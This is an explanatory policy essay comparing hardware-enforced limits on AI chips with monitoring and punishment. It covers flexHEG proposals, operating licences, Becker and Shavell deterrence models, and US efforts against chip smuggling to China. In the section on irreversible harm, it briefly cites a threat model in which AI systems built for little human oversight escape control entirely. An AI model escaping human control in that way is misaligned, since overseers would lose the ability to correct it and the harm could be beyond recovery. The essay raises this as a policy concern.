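# Enforcing Rules on AI Chips by Prevention in Hardware or by Monitoring and Punishment

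## Three ways to enforce a rule on AI computing

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on, mainly AI chips. These are processors specialised for training and running AI models, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres. A government that wants to limit what developers train can restrict the sale of these chips, monitor how their owners use them and penalise misuse. It could also require manufacturers to build the limit into the chip, so that a forbidden computation does not run. For training runs, built-in limits have only been proposed. Their supporters argue that fines and prison terms come too late if a single violation could do irreversible harm.

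### Chips and FLOP

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them repeatedly as the model processes data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single operation on a chip, such as a multiplication. The total FLOP for a training run measures how much computation went into the model. That total is only a rough guide to what the model can do, but a regulator can at least quantify it.

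A training run of 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) would take more than 3,000 years on one chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the pace of a modern data-centre chip. Ten thousand such chips, with no time lost, would take a little under four months. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 mechanisms from an engineer's point of view, writes that the training runs behind the most capable models use hundreds or thousands of chips. Splitting the work this way complicates enforcement. Each of the 10,000 chips does only a ten-thousandth of the work, and nothing in its own activity shows that the whole run has crossed a limit, so a person or system has to add up the contributions.

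The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, attaches duties to such a total. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report large training runs, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Both relied on figures that developers supplied. According to Ansari, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical means of checking them. Fixed thresholds also become outdated, because training compute for leading models has doubled about every six months. One group of researchers wants the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

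### Firmware, keys and attestations

An owner can replace ordinary software, so a limit written there binds only owners who choose to respect it. The proposals for AI chips therefore start with firmware, the basic program that a chip loads when it powers on and that controls how its circuits behave. To stop owners from replacing the firmware too, manufacturers use pairs of signing keys. The holder of the private key, which stays secret, can compute a signature for a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that this holder signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. A manufacturer that fixes its public key in the circuitry can make the chip reject any firmware without a valid signature.

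A chip can also hold a private key of its own and use it to sign an attestation, a statement about its identity, software or state. A regulator can check the signature remotely and learn which chip produced the statement and what firmware it was running. The weak point is the private key, since anyone who extracts it can sign false statements that look genuine.

Much of this is already on the market. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, leaves the factory with keys fused into it, checks the signature on its firmware and produces attestation reports, as Ansari describes. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives more familiar examples. iPhones use such mechanisms to block unauthorised apps, Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, and many multiplayer games use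 them to combat cheating. CNAS also warned that manufacturers do not typically design the commercial versions to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the chip. A company or state set on breaking a rule about training would be that kind of attacker.

### Preventing, detecting and punishing

Suppose a law forbids anyone to take a training run past 10^26 FLOP unless the model has passed a safety evaluation, a set of tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, use almost the same rule to illustrate what a chip could enforce. Because the model does not exist before training, it has to be evaluated partway through the run, before the run passes the limit.

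To prevent a violation, the chips would keep a shared count of the run's FLOP. At 10^26 they would check for a signed record that the model had passed. Without one, they would stop the training run, whether the developer meant to break the law or had never heard of it.

With detection, officials would look for signs of large runs in electricity use, cloud companies' billing records, inspections or attestations, and compare what they found with the list of evaluated models. They might discover an unapproved run in its first week or a month after it had finished, but the discovery itself would not switch off the chips.

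A court or agency can punish a violation only if it knows who committed it. It would then fine the developer, imprison the people responsible or cut the company off from new chips. Punishment is meant mainly to deter people who have not yet broken the rule. A developer who expects the penalty to outweigh the gain from a violation has a reason to run the evaluation first.

Ansari sorts hardware mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and counts both blocking a violation beforehand and penalizing it afterwards as enforcement. For the 10^26 rule, though, the distinction between blocking and penalizing is the one that matters. Penalties need monitoring, because no fine will deter a developer who is sure that nobody will find the run, and monitoring changes little if the developer knows there is no penalty.

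Bills before the US Congress in late 2026 follow this division. The Chip Security Act would require a way to locate advanced chips but would not disable a chip found in the wrong country, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026). Nvidia already has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that verifies which chips a customer has and where they are. Nvidia says it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. An official could not tell from location alone whether a run had passed 10^26 FLOP.

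The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, comes closer to the example. Companies would need government authorisation to develop certain advanced models, and people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The AI Kill Switch Act also relies on penalties, despite its name. Companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to use it. But the company would still carry out the shutdown itself, and could be fined up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026).

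Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) write in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that rules built into hardware "directly prevent violations, rather than relying on some kind of oversight" and a system of punishments. They think this would be most useful where deterrence fails, as with terrorist groups that are indifferent to punishment or states strong enough to resist it. The closest plan in Congress comes from Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, who told reporters that he would introduce a bill in 2027 requiring each advanced chip to verify its licence before going online. His earlier plan, reported by Reuters, combined tracking chips with preventing unlicensed ones from starting up. Both plans would control who may use a chip, but neither would check what the chip is being used to train.

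Even the designers of hardware enforcement have doubts about how far it can work without monitoring and punishment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) defines "secure enough" as making violations difficult and detectable enough to change a potential violator's calculation of costs and benefits. This standard relies on deterrence, and the plan for meeting it includes inspections and rewards for whistleblowers.

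### Where the proposals came from

The idea grew out of American export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and CNAS's January 2024 report started from the difficulty of enforcing those restrictions against smugglers. CNAS proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and, where the authorities required it, the chip had a current operating licence. An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip stops working or works only in part. CNAS estimated that the module would take leading firms 18 months to four years of work, and proposed using it alongside chip tracking and some inspections. Later that year, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) presented such mechanisms as a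 third path between blanket export controls and oversight that invades privacy.

The short memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (August 2024) addresses international rules on AI. It argues that penalties after the fact would probably not be enough on their own to prevent a catastrophe. It proposes flexHEG, a design that joins a small processor guarding the AI chip to a tamper-proof enclosure. Each device would check compliance locally, which, according to the memo, would remove the need for central chip registries, location tracking and human inspections.

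They also believed that a concerted research effort could produce compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. That date now looks optimistic, because in April 2026 Ansari still rated on-chip FLOP counting and hardware off-switches as needing research and development, the category for plausible ideas without working prototypes. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026), which draws on surveys like Ansari's, describes the enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals that engineers could not yet build from.

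### Four kinds of guarantee

The researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, originally envisioned flexHEG as bug-free, tamper-proof chips that would enforce an internationally agreed ruleset entirely by themselves, without any authority knowing who owned them or where they were. In 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, concluded that key parts of this vision were probably out of reach for early versions. They widened the definition so that the same hardware could provide four kinds of guarantee: verification, rules, binding commitments and discretionary enforcement.

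In verification, the mildest of the three methods, a chip's user proves to another party that a claim about the chip or its use is true. A developer could prove that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train without revealing the exact figure, or that a larger model had passed its evaluation. It is harder to prove that no forbidden run took place anywhere in a data centre, because the operator would have to account for everything the chips did and show that the declared work adds up to their full capacity, leaving no room for a hidden run. Petrie and colleagues call this compute accounting. Verification doesn't block any use of a chip, and a user can decline to prove anything. Others must then draw their own conclusions and respond, so in practice verification is a cooperative form of monitoring.

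Rules would prevent violations in the hardware itself. The manufacturer would load a ruleset at the factory, and the chip would apply it automatically and equally to every user. In the example, chips would block any operation that took an unevaluated model over the limit. Changing the ruleset would require signatures from whoever holds that authority, which could be anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. Petrie and colleagues expect rules to be both more secure and more private than verification backed by penalties. They concede that rules are harder to build and give whoever sets them great power at very little cost.

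With a binding commitment, the chips' owner chooses the rule. For example, two rival developers might each lock their own chips under the 10^26 limit for a year. Neither could undo its lock early, and each could check that the other's was in place. If both had promised to renew their locks some months before they expired, a developer planning to break away would have to miss the renewal date while its chips were still locked, which would warn the other.

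Discretionary enforcement relies on an authority's approval instead of a general rule, so the authority can treat users differently. A regulator might issue a licence for a run above 10^26 FLOP after seeing the evaluation results, or require a current licence for any use of the chip. The licence has to expire because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block an order to stop, but an owner who needs a renewal gains nothing by blocking messages. Location restrictions work similarly, putting a chip into a restricted mode if it cannot confirm that it is near an approved server. To limit the authority's power, Petrie and colleagues suggest a fallback called a baseline ruleset, which would let small clusters and workloads approved in advance keep running after a licence lapsed.

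An operating licence can serve either prevention or punishment. If a regulator requires one before every large run, an unevaluated model never gets past the limit. CNAS also envisaged using licences against owners found by the authorities to have acquired chips illegally, and against owners who refused a legally required verification. Letting the licence lapse in such a case is a sanction, even though a chip carries it out, and nobody can impose it until someone discovers the violation.

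## How monitoring and punishment deter, and how they have worked for AI chips

### Becker's model

A sanction deters people only if they expect to face it. The economist Gary Becker formalized this idea in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), an article that helped found the economics of law enforcement. In his model, a potential offender compares what he would gain from the crime with what he would lose if punished, and discounts that loss by the chance that he will escape punishment.

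In the simplest version, the offender obeys the law when

p × s > g

Here p is the probability that the authorities catch and punish the violator, s is the size of the sanction and g is the violator's gain. Suppose that an illegal training run would bring a company a gain of $30 million and that the company puts the chance of punishment at 10%. The break-even sanction is then $300 million, because for every nine times the company kept its $30 million, it would be punished once and lose a net $270 million. With any larger sanction, the company would lose money on average. If the court also confiscates the gain, the break-even fine is $270 million, because the confiscation takes the other $30 million.

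Becker's own formula uses utility, the value a person places on an outcome, instead of money, to allow for different attitudes to risk. The offender's expected utility is p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), where p is the probability of punishment, Y is his income from the crime, f is the punishment converted into money and U converts money into utility. Raising the punishment by a tenth deters a cautious person more than raising the probability by a tenth, while someone who enjoys risk is deterred more by the higher probability. Becker noted that the common belief that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity can only be true if offenders enjoy risk.

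For someone indifferent to risk, doubling the probability of punishment deters as much as doubling the sanction. But raising the probability costs more, because detection takes investigators, inspections and trials, while a court can double a fine at almost no expense. On cost alone, a government should therefore catch few offenders and punish them very heavily. With a 1% chance of punishment, the company in the example would have to face a sanction above 3,000 to be deterred.

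However, a company cannot pay more than it owns, and a shell company owns almost nothing. If the most an offender can lose is 100, the probability of punishment has to rise above 30% to deter it, or above 60% if the most it can lose is 50.

Raising the chance of detection through more inspections means intruding on more people who have done nothing wrong. If one of 1,000 data centres hides a forbidden run, and inspectors always recognise such a run when they visit, then visiting 100 sites at random gives them a 10% chance of finding it. For a 30% chance they must visit 300 sites, at least 299 of them innocent, or 600 if they overlook the run half the time. Remote monitoring can replace some of the visits, but then somebody holds a running record of what lawful owners do with their chips. Good leads would let inspectors leave most of those owners alone, which is one reason to pay informers.

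Becker's condition also assumes that a fine or prison sentence can deter the offender, which is not true of some terrorists and governments. Smugglers work for money, so they should fit the model well, and American export controls on AI chips are therefore a fair test of it. The controls restrict shipments rather than training runs, but they cover the same hardware, and once a chip has left the United States, enforcement depends almost entirely on detection and penalties.

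### How many chips reached China

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate that about 140,000 AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The researchers also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

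Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, published a later and more detailed estimate in *Diversion and resale* (2026). The estimate is in H100-equivalents, so a newer, faster chip counts as more than one. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with 90% confidence that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The median would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

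Epoch estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. First, it collected indictments and press investigations, which together allege that almost 300,000 H100-equivalents were missing or on their way to China. It reduced this total to account for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each might sell in a year (204 to 12,000 in normal periods), and added an allowance for chips that bypass such sellers. The median estimate was about 530,000 from the allegations and about 700,000 from the seller counts. Epoch combined the two, with more weight on the estimate from allegations because indictments often give specific quantities.

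Epoch's estimate depends most on the share of diverted computing power that has been discovered, which is also its least certain input. Epoch could not measure this share, so it assumed a range of 10% to 80%, with a median of 25%. It based this assumption partly on research on tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25%, and on corporate fraud, where it is about 33%.

The documented total also depends heavily on two cases, servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and chips missing from Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, which together make up nearly nine-tenths of it. If Megaspeed's missing chips turned out to be in a warehouse, the documented total would fall by well over a third.

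ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same two years, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This is fairly weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch used part of CNAS's method for the Chinese end.

Customs records provide more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trading partners' records often disagree for reasons other than smuggling, though rarely by a factor of six. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to identify three routes by which restricted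 Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users, including direct acquisition by universities and research institutes.

Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights of leading Chinese models. DePue found signs of training on Blackwell chips, a generation that the United States does not allow Nvidia to sell to China. These signs don't prove smuggling, since the developers could have rented the chips in Malaysia or elsewhere, which American rules generally permitted at the time. The evidence also came too late to affect the training.

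In an October 2026 statement to MIT Technology Review, reported by Infobae, Nvidia called the diversion found by authorities and the press insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's median estimate. Even the 300,000 H100-equivalents in public allegations would equal about a quarter of what China has bought legally or made itself.

### The agency and the prosecutions

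The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces the export controls. In June 2025 its total budget was $191 million a year, and the White House had asked Congress to raise it to $313 million for 2026. According to CNAS, its enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms, even though Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the new chip rules had greatly increased its workload since 2022. The enforcement budget was about $55 million, while CNAS estimated that smugglers had made about $140 million from just three cases reported in the press.

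The Justice Department prosecutes the criminal cases, the largest of which so far is the Supermicro case. In March 2026 the department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle advanced AI chips to China, according to a congressional committee's press release carried by Asianet Newsable. Prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees helped send servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, which passed them on to China.

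As Epoch AI notes, the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth of servers to China, shipped in April and May 2025. But prosecutors also say that the front company could not have stored or used the quantities it was buying, and that most of its servers went to China through brokers. Epoch therefore treats anything from half to all of the $2.5 billion as diverted. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public. The charges came about ten months after the traced shipments, and the servers could have been in use in China during that time.

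Other cases are much smaller. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced an indictment over chips allegedly sent through Thailand and Malaysia. Epoch also lists a plea deal over chips equivalent to 1,776 H100s, which apparently did reach China, and a case involving 400 older A100 chips. Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 on suspicion of diverting servers worth $390 million.

Megaspeed came under suspicion well before anyone penalised it. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia inventoried the company's sites, it found only about 86,000. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times account that Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed until Nvidia's legal team contacted them, and that the case passed to the Justice Department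 in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

Nvidia says it cut off Megaspeed in June 2025. Yet in November 2025 the company brought about $787 million worth of Nvidia's GB300 processors into Malaysia, at least 17,544 of them, according to trade records that Bloomberg examined and Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) relays. The Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, until 23 November 2026. Megaspeed says it obeys export law and will cooperate with the American authorities.

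Becker's p is the probability of a sanction, so it depends on both whether officials notice a suspect and whether they pursue one. Other smugglers can read the same newspapers and revise their own estimates of p.

### Whether smuggling pays

In CNAS's figures, the three cases with combined profits of $140 million earned an average of about $47 million each. CNAS also calculated that several of the smuggling cases documented in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. As a rough estimate, a smuggler who gains $47 million and risks a $200 million penalty would break even if the chance of being penalized were 47 divided by 200, or about 23%.

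Epoch's median detection rate of 25% would be just enough. But Epoch counts a newspaper investigation as detection, and newspapers cannot impose fines. CNAS observes that Chinese smuggling of American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. If only one exposed case in five ended with the smuggler paying the fine in full, the probability of punishment would fall to 5%, and the fine would have to exceed $900 million. Prison adds to the penalty, but only for people the United States or a cooperating government can arrest. Most of the Chinese sellers interviewed in press reports confirmed that they used foreign shell companies, which are easy to abandon.

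Export rules also affect how much smugglers gain. Epoch puts resale prices in China at perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, and part of that mark-up exists only because exporting the chips there is illegal. The incentive to smuggle grew in April 2025, when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China over the following three months. Demand on the grey market appeared to ease after the United States lifted the restriction in July. A government can evidently reduce smuggling by permitting sales, but it then gives up part of what the control was meant to achieve.

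Epoch's median estimate of smuggling rose from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. This growth doesn't by itself show that penalties had become less effective, because the chips had become more powerful and the reward for smuggling them had risen. Nobody can observe how much smuggling there would have been without the controls. The estimates do suggest that the expected penalty was too small to keep large, organised smugglers out of the trade. Congress has mostly responded by trying to raise the chance of detection.

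### Rewards for informers

The Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which the Senate passed in May 2026, would pay people who report illegal chip exports. An informer whose original information led to a successful case would receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. A $200 million fine would bring the informer $20 million to $60 million. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for reports. It would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and then update the informer every 30 days. The bill would also forbid employers to dismiss or harass employees who lawfully report violations.

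The model for such schemes is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. The programme has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2011, from which CNAS infers penalties of $7 billion to $22 billion. Smuggling on the scale of the Supermicro case needs buyers, brokers, accountants and warehouse staff, and any of them could report it. With their tips, investigators would know where to look, so law-abiding chip owners would not face extra monitoring.

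The rewards come out of fines, though, so they depend on the company being able to pay. An employee of an American server maker can expect that it will be, but a clerk at a front company in Southeast Asia has less reason to, because the company may have no assets left by the time a court orders it to pay. After the Senate vote, the bill went to the House of Representatives.

### The Chip Security Act

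The Chip Security Act would make exported chips easier to track. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, sponsored the Senate version.

The committee's text would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The definition covers some methods that do not involve the chip. The Commerce Department could accept on-site audits, written declarations by companies about where their chips are, or location signals that a chip sends when it comes online. The declarations are sometimes called attestations, but they carry no cryptographic signature from a chip. The department would need to choose only one method.

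Written declarations offer the least protection. Chinese chip sellers have told reporters about shipments of chips labelled as tea or toys, and a smuggler willing to mislabel a shipment would presumably also sign a false declaration.

Audits can also fail because owners can move equipment between visits. In *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk given soon after the bill's introduction, Foster described a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia had inspected and found in order. He said it was empty when the inspectors returned a week or two later. The committee's text calls for "periodic" audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that this does not require random or short-notice visits, so owners could move illegal equipment in or out before the auditors arrive. She has no legal experience, but the weakness is plain,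 and nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for the same reason.

Location signals are harder to evade. A trusted server sends the chip a signed challenge, and the time the chip takes to answer puts an upper limit on its distance from the server. MIT Technology Review considers this the toughest of the permitted options. Infobae reports that in September 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that it was also the cheapest.

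The bill would give the Commerce Department generous deadlines. The department would have a year from enactment to require a mechanism, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would also have a year to write a rule requiring companies to notify BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is still outside the forbidden countries, or when they find evidence of tampering. It would have up to two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, then two more years in which it could require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the basic requirement would be due by December 2027 and any stronger one by around the end of 2030.

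Rehman also points to a provision that would let the department record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. She thinks keeping this record should be compulsory. Without it, BIS would learn that a chip had stopped responding but might not know which chips had last been near it, or who else had bought from the same dealer.

On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for the last half century. House and Senate leaders had already approved, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed. The journalist Maggie Eastland reported this from unnamed sources, who said the bill had changed little. The negotiators had not yet published the final text, so the deadlines in the March version may have changed. Congress still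 had to pass the package before the bill could become law.

### Whether Nvidia can track its chips

Industry groups opposed the bill, arguing that the technology was not ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, gave a different account in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November. He said that when technical safeguards came up in his discussions with Nvidia, its representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of the interview, adds that they never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

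Former congressional staff told the news site Semafor the opposite, that in 2025 Nvidia had called the tracking requirement impossible. According to Freedom Bunker, the company said that tracking would take entirely new technology and that smugglers could still easily fake a location. Both accounts could be accurate, since they concern different conversations, but at most one of them describes what Nvidia's engineers believed.

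The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop" and says that working prototypes already run on H100 chips. It also objects to the industry's demand for proof at global scale before any mandate takes effect, arguing that nobody can test a system globally while the industry resists deploying it. Trade groups separately object that tracking would make foreign buyers distrust American products, which could be true even if the technology works well.

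Nvidia itself then weakened the case for infeasibility. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify in the Senate, it announced that neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Nvidia said the purpose was to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

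To use Fleet Intelligence, a customer installs a program on its servers that reads data from the chips and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, the program also collects cryptographic attestations that the hardware is genuine and its configuration intact, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers can present the results to BIS during an audit. Nvidia also plans to keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

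According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or disclose any penalty for customers who fail to comply. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's finding that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is usually enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighboring warehouses it is in. The tool covers about 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported.

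Nobody hiding a server in Shenzhen would install the program on it, so in practice the warning sign is a chip that stops reporting. Someone then has to notice, compare the missing chip with sales records and visit the site while the chip can still be traced. Faults and power cuts will also stop chips from reporting, so a system that monitors hundreds of thousands of chips could produce many false alarms. BIS would need far more staff to follow them up than its 2025 budget allowed.

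### Who is using the chip

Forbidden users can also use chips remotely. Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and a location check would not detect this. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters now need government permission to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China.

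To enforce this, officials need to know who a data centre's customers are, who owns those customers and how much computing power each one uses. This is much more information than a building's location, and most of the customers they examine will be entitled to the service. The industry has resisted such disclosure before. In January 2026, during talks about selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, officials wanted sellers to identify the cloud customers who would use the chips. Nvidia's general counsel called the demand a deal-killer, according to Semafor's reporting in Freedom Bunker.

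Even complete knowledge of the customers would leave out what they compute, and a rule like the 10^26 FLOP limit depends on that.

### Finding a smuggled chip and stopping it

None of these measures would switch a chip off. If the Chip Security Act works as its sponsors hope, BIS will learn that a server has gone missing and may be able to prosecute the people who sold it, but the server will keep running in China.

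Foster acknowledged in his talk that location checks don't "actually stop you from stealing the chips", and that a whole data centre could still disappear. His answer is the operating licence he now plans to propose in 2027. In the version he described, the chip would check its licence whenever it started up, and its owner might have to renew it every six months. The original Chip Security Act called only for a study of the idea.

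Foster wants licences partly to support other rules. He expects governments to require the owners of large clusters to report how they use them, and an owner who stopped reporting would have to explain why at the next renewal. An official could then punish the owner by declining to renew the licence, without having to find the owner's assets or persuade a foreign court to act.

For smuggled chips, the licence would deter mainly by reducing the gain, the third quantity in Becker's condition. A server that may stop within six months is worth much less to a buyer in China than one that will run for years, so smugglers would have to charge less. They might then give up even if the chance of prosecution stayed low. This assumes that the buyer cannot disable the check or renew the licence under a false name. Preventing false renewals would still require monitoring, because the issuer needs some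 evidence of where a chip is and who holds it.

The length of the licence also matters. 10,000 smuggled chips with six months left on their licences could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take a little under four months.

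## When harm cannot be undone

A government that fails to stop a chip smuggler can still prosecute him later and tighten its rules. Supporters of on-chip enforcement worry about a violation that leaves no time to do either. If an unevaluated model escaped its developer's control and caused a catastrophe, punishment would not undo the harm, and the courts themselves might not survive.

### The mootness argument

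*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, questions relying on penalties because an AI catastrophe "could render any such enforcement action moot". If so, it argues, every major player needs high confidence that no other player has the technical option of breaking the rules. A promise not to break them, even one backed by penalties, would not give that confidence.

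A longer report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), describes two cases in which blocking violations on the chip would be particularly valuable. In the first, the consequences of a violation are so far-reaching that nobody could recover from them. In the second, the consequences "would undermine the ability for any actor to punish it". The report adds that the violator might not intend these consequences.

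Irreversible harm makes punishment moot only if it also destroys the institutions that would punish. Murder is irreversible, yet legal systems rely on punishment to deter it, and this can work because a potential murderer expects the courts to still exist afterward. When harm is irreversible, repair and compensation are impossible, and a government can't learn from the first violation in time to avoid the damage. But irreversibility doesn't by itself weaken the threat of prison.

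The threat of punishment becomes empty only if the violation disables whoever would carry it out. In their 2025 report, Petrie and colleagues describe two ways this might happen. AI systems built to need little human oversight might escape control entirely, which could threaten humanity's existence. Or a leading state might use AI to speed up its own AI research until it had a massive technological advantage over its rivals. In the second scenario, the violation would work as the state intended and make it too strong to punish. Petrie and colleagues call all these risks speculative to various degrees.

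### When to prevent and when to punish

Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School developed much of economists' general theory of the choice between preventing violations and punishing them. In *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement* (1993), he classified methods of enforcement by the type of sanction, when the law intervenes and who takes the action. He set out the theory more fully in *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (2003).

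The state can intervene before an act, usually by making the act impossible, as when it fences in a reservoir so that nobody can pollute it. It can also punish a dangerous act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel for opening without the required sprinklers. Or it can wait for harm and make the person responsible pay, as tort law (civil compensation for injuries) does.

The rule that no model may pass 10^26 FLOP without a safety evaluation could be enforced in three ways. A chip that stops the run would prevent the violation, as a fence does. A penalty for continuing the run unevaluated would punish the act, like a fine for missing sprinklers. A tort claim would have to wait until the finished model had hurt someone. American export controls also punish acts, because selling a restricted chip without permission is an offence whatever the buyer does with it.

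*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that determine whether society should rely on liability for harm or regulate the risky activity directly: how much the authorities know compared with the people they regulate, whether those people could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to administer.

The less the authorities know about the danger of an act, the later they should intervene, because harm is evidence of danger. Shavell reasons that if officials can't tell which gun owners will threaten people, they may do better to punish those who brandish a gun than to ban carrying one. Earlier intervention makes more sense when the state knows more. If it knows that an insecticide causes cancer and the farmer doesn't, it might ban the insecticide, or simply tell him. AI developers usually know more about their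 models than officials do, which counts against early intervention. But developers may not know whether a new model is dangerous either, and it would be reckless to wait for a catastrophe to find out.

Inability to pay already limits what a fine can do to a smuggler's shell company, and it bears most directly on catastrophes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electricity company worth $100 million that might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

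In his model, x is the amount spent on safety, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that spending, and L is the loss if one occurs. Society would like the company to choose the x that minimises

x + p(x) × L

But a company indifferent to risk, with assets y smaller than L, will minimise

x + p(x) × y

A company can lose no more than it is worth, so it spends on safety as if an accident could cost no more than that. Suppose an AI company worth $10 billion could cause a $1 trillion disaster, and a $200 million safety programme would cut the probability of the disaster from 1% to 0.1%. The programme would save society $9 billion on average but save the company only $90 million, so the company would not pay for it.

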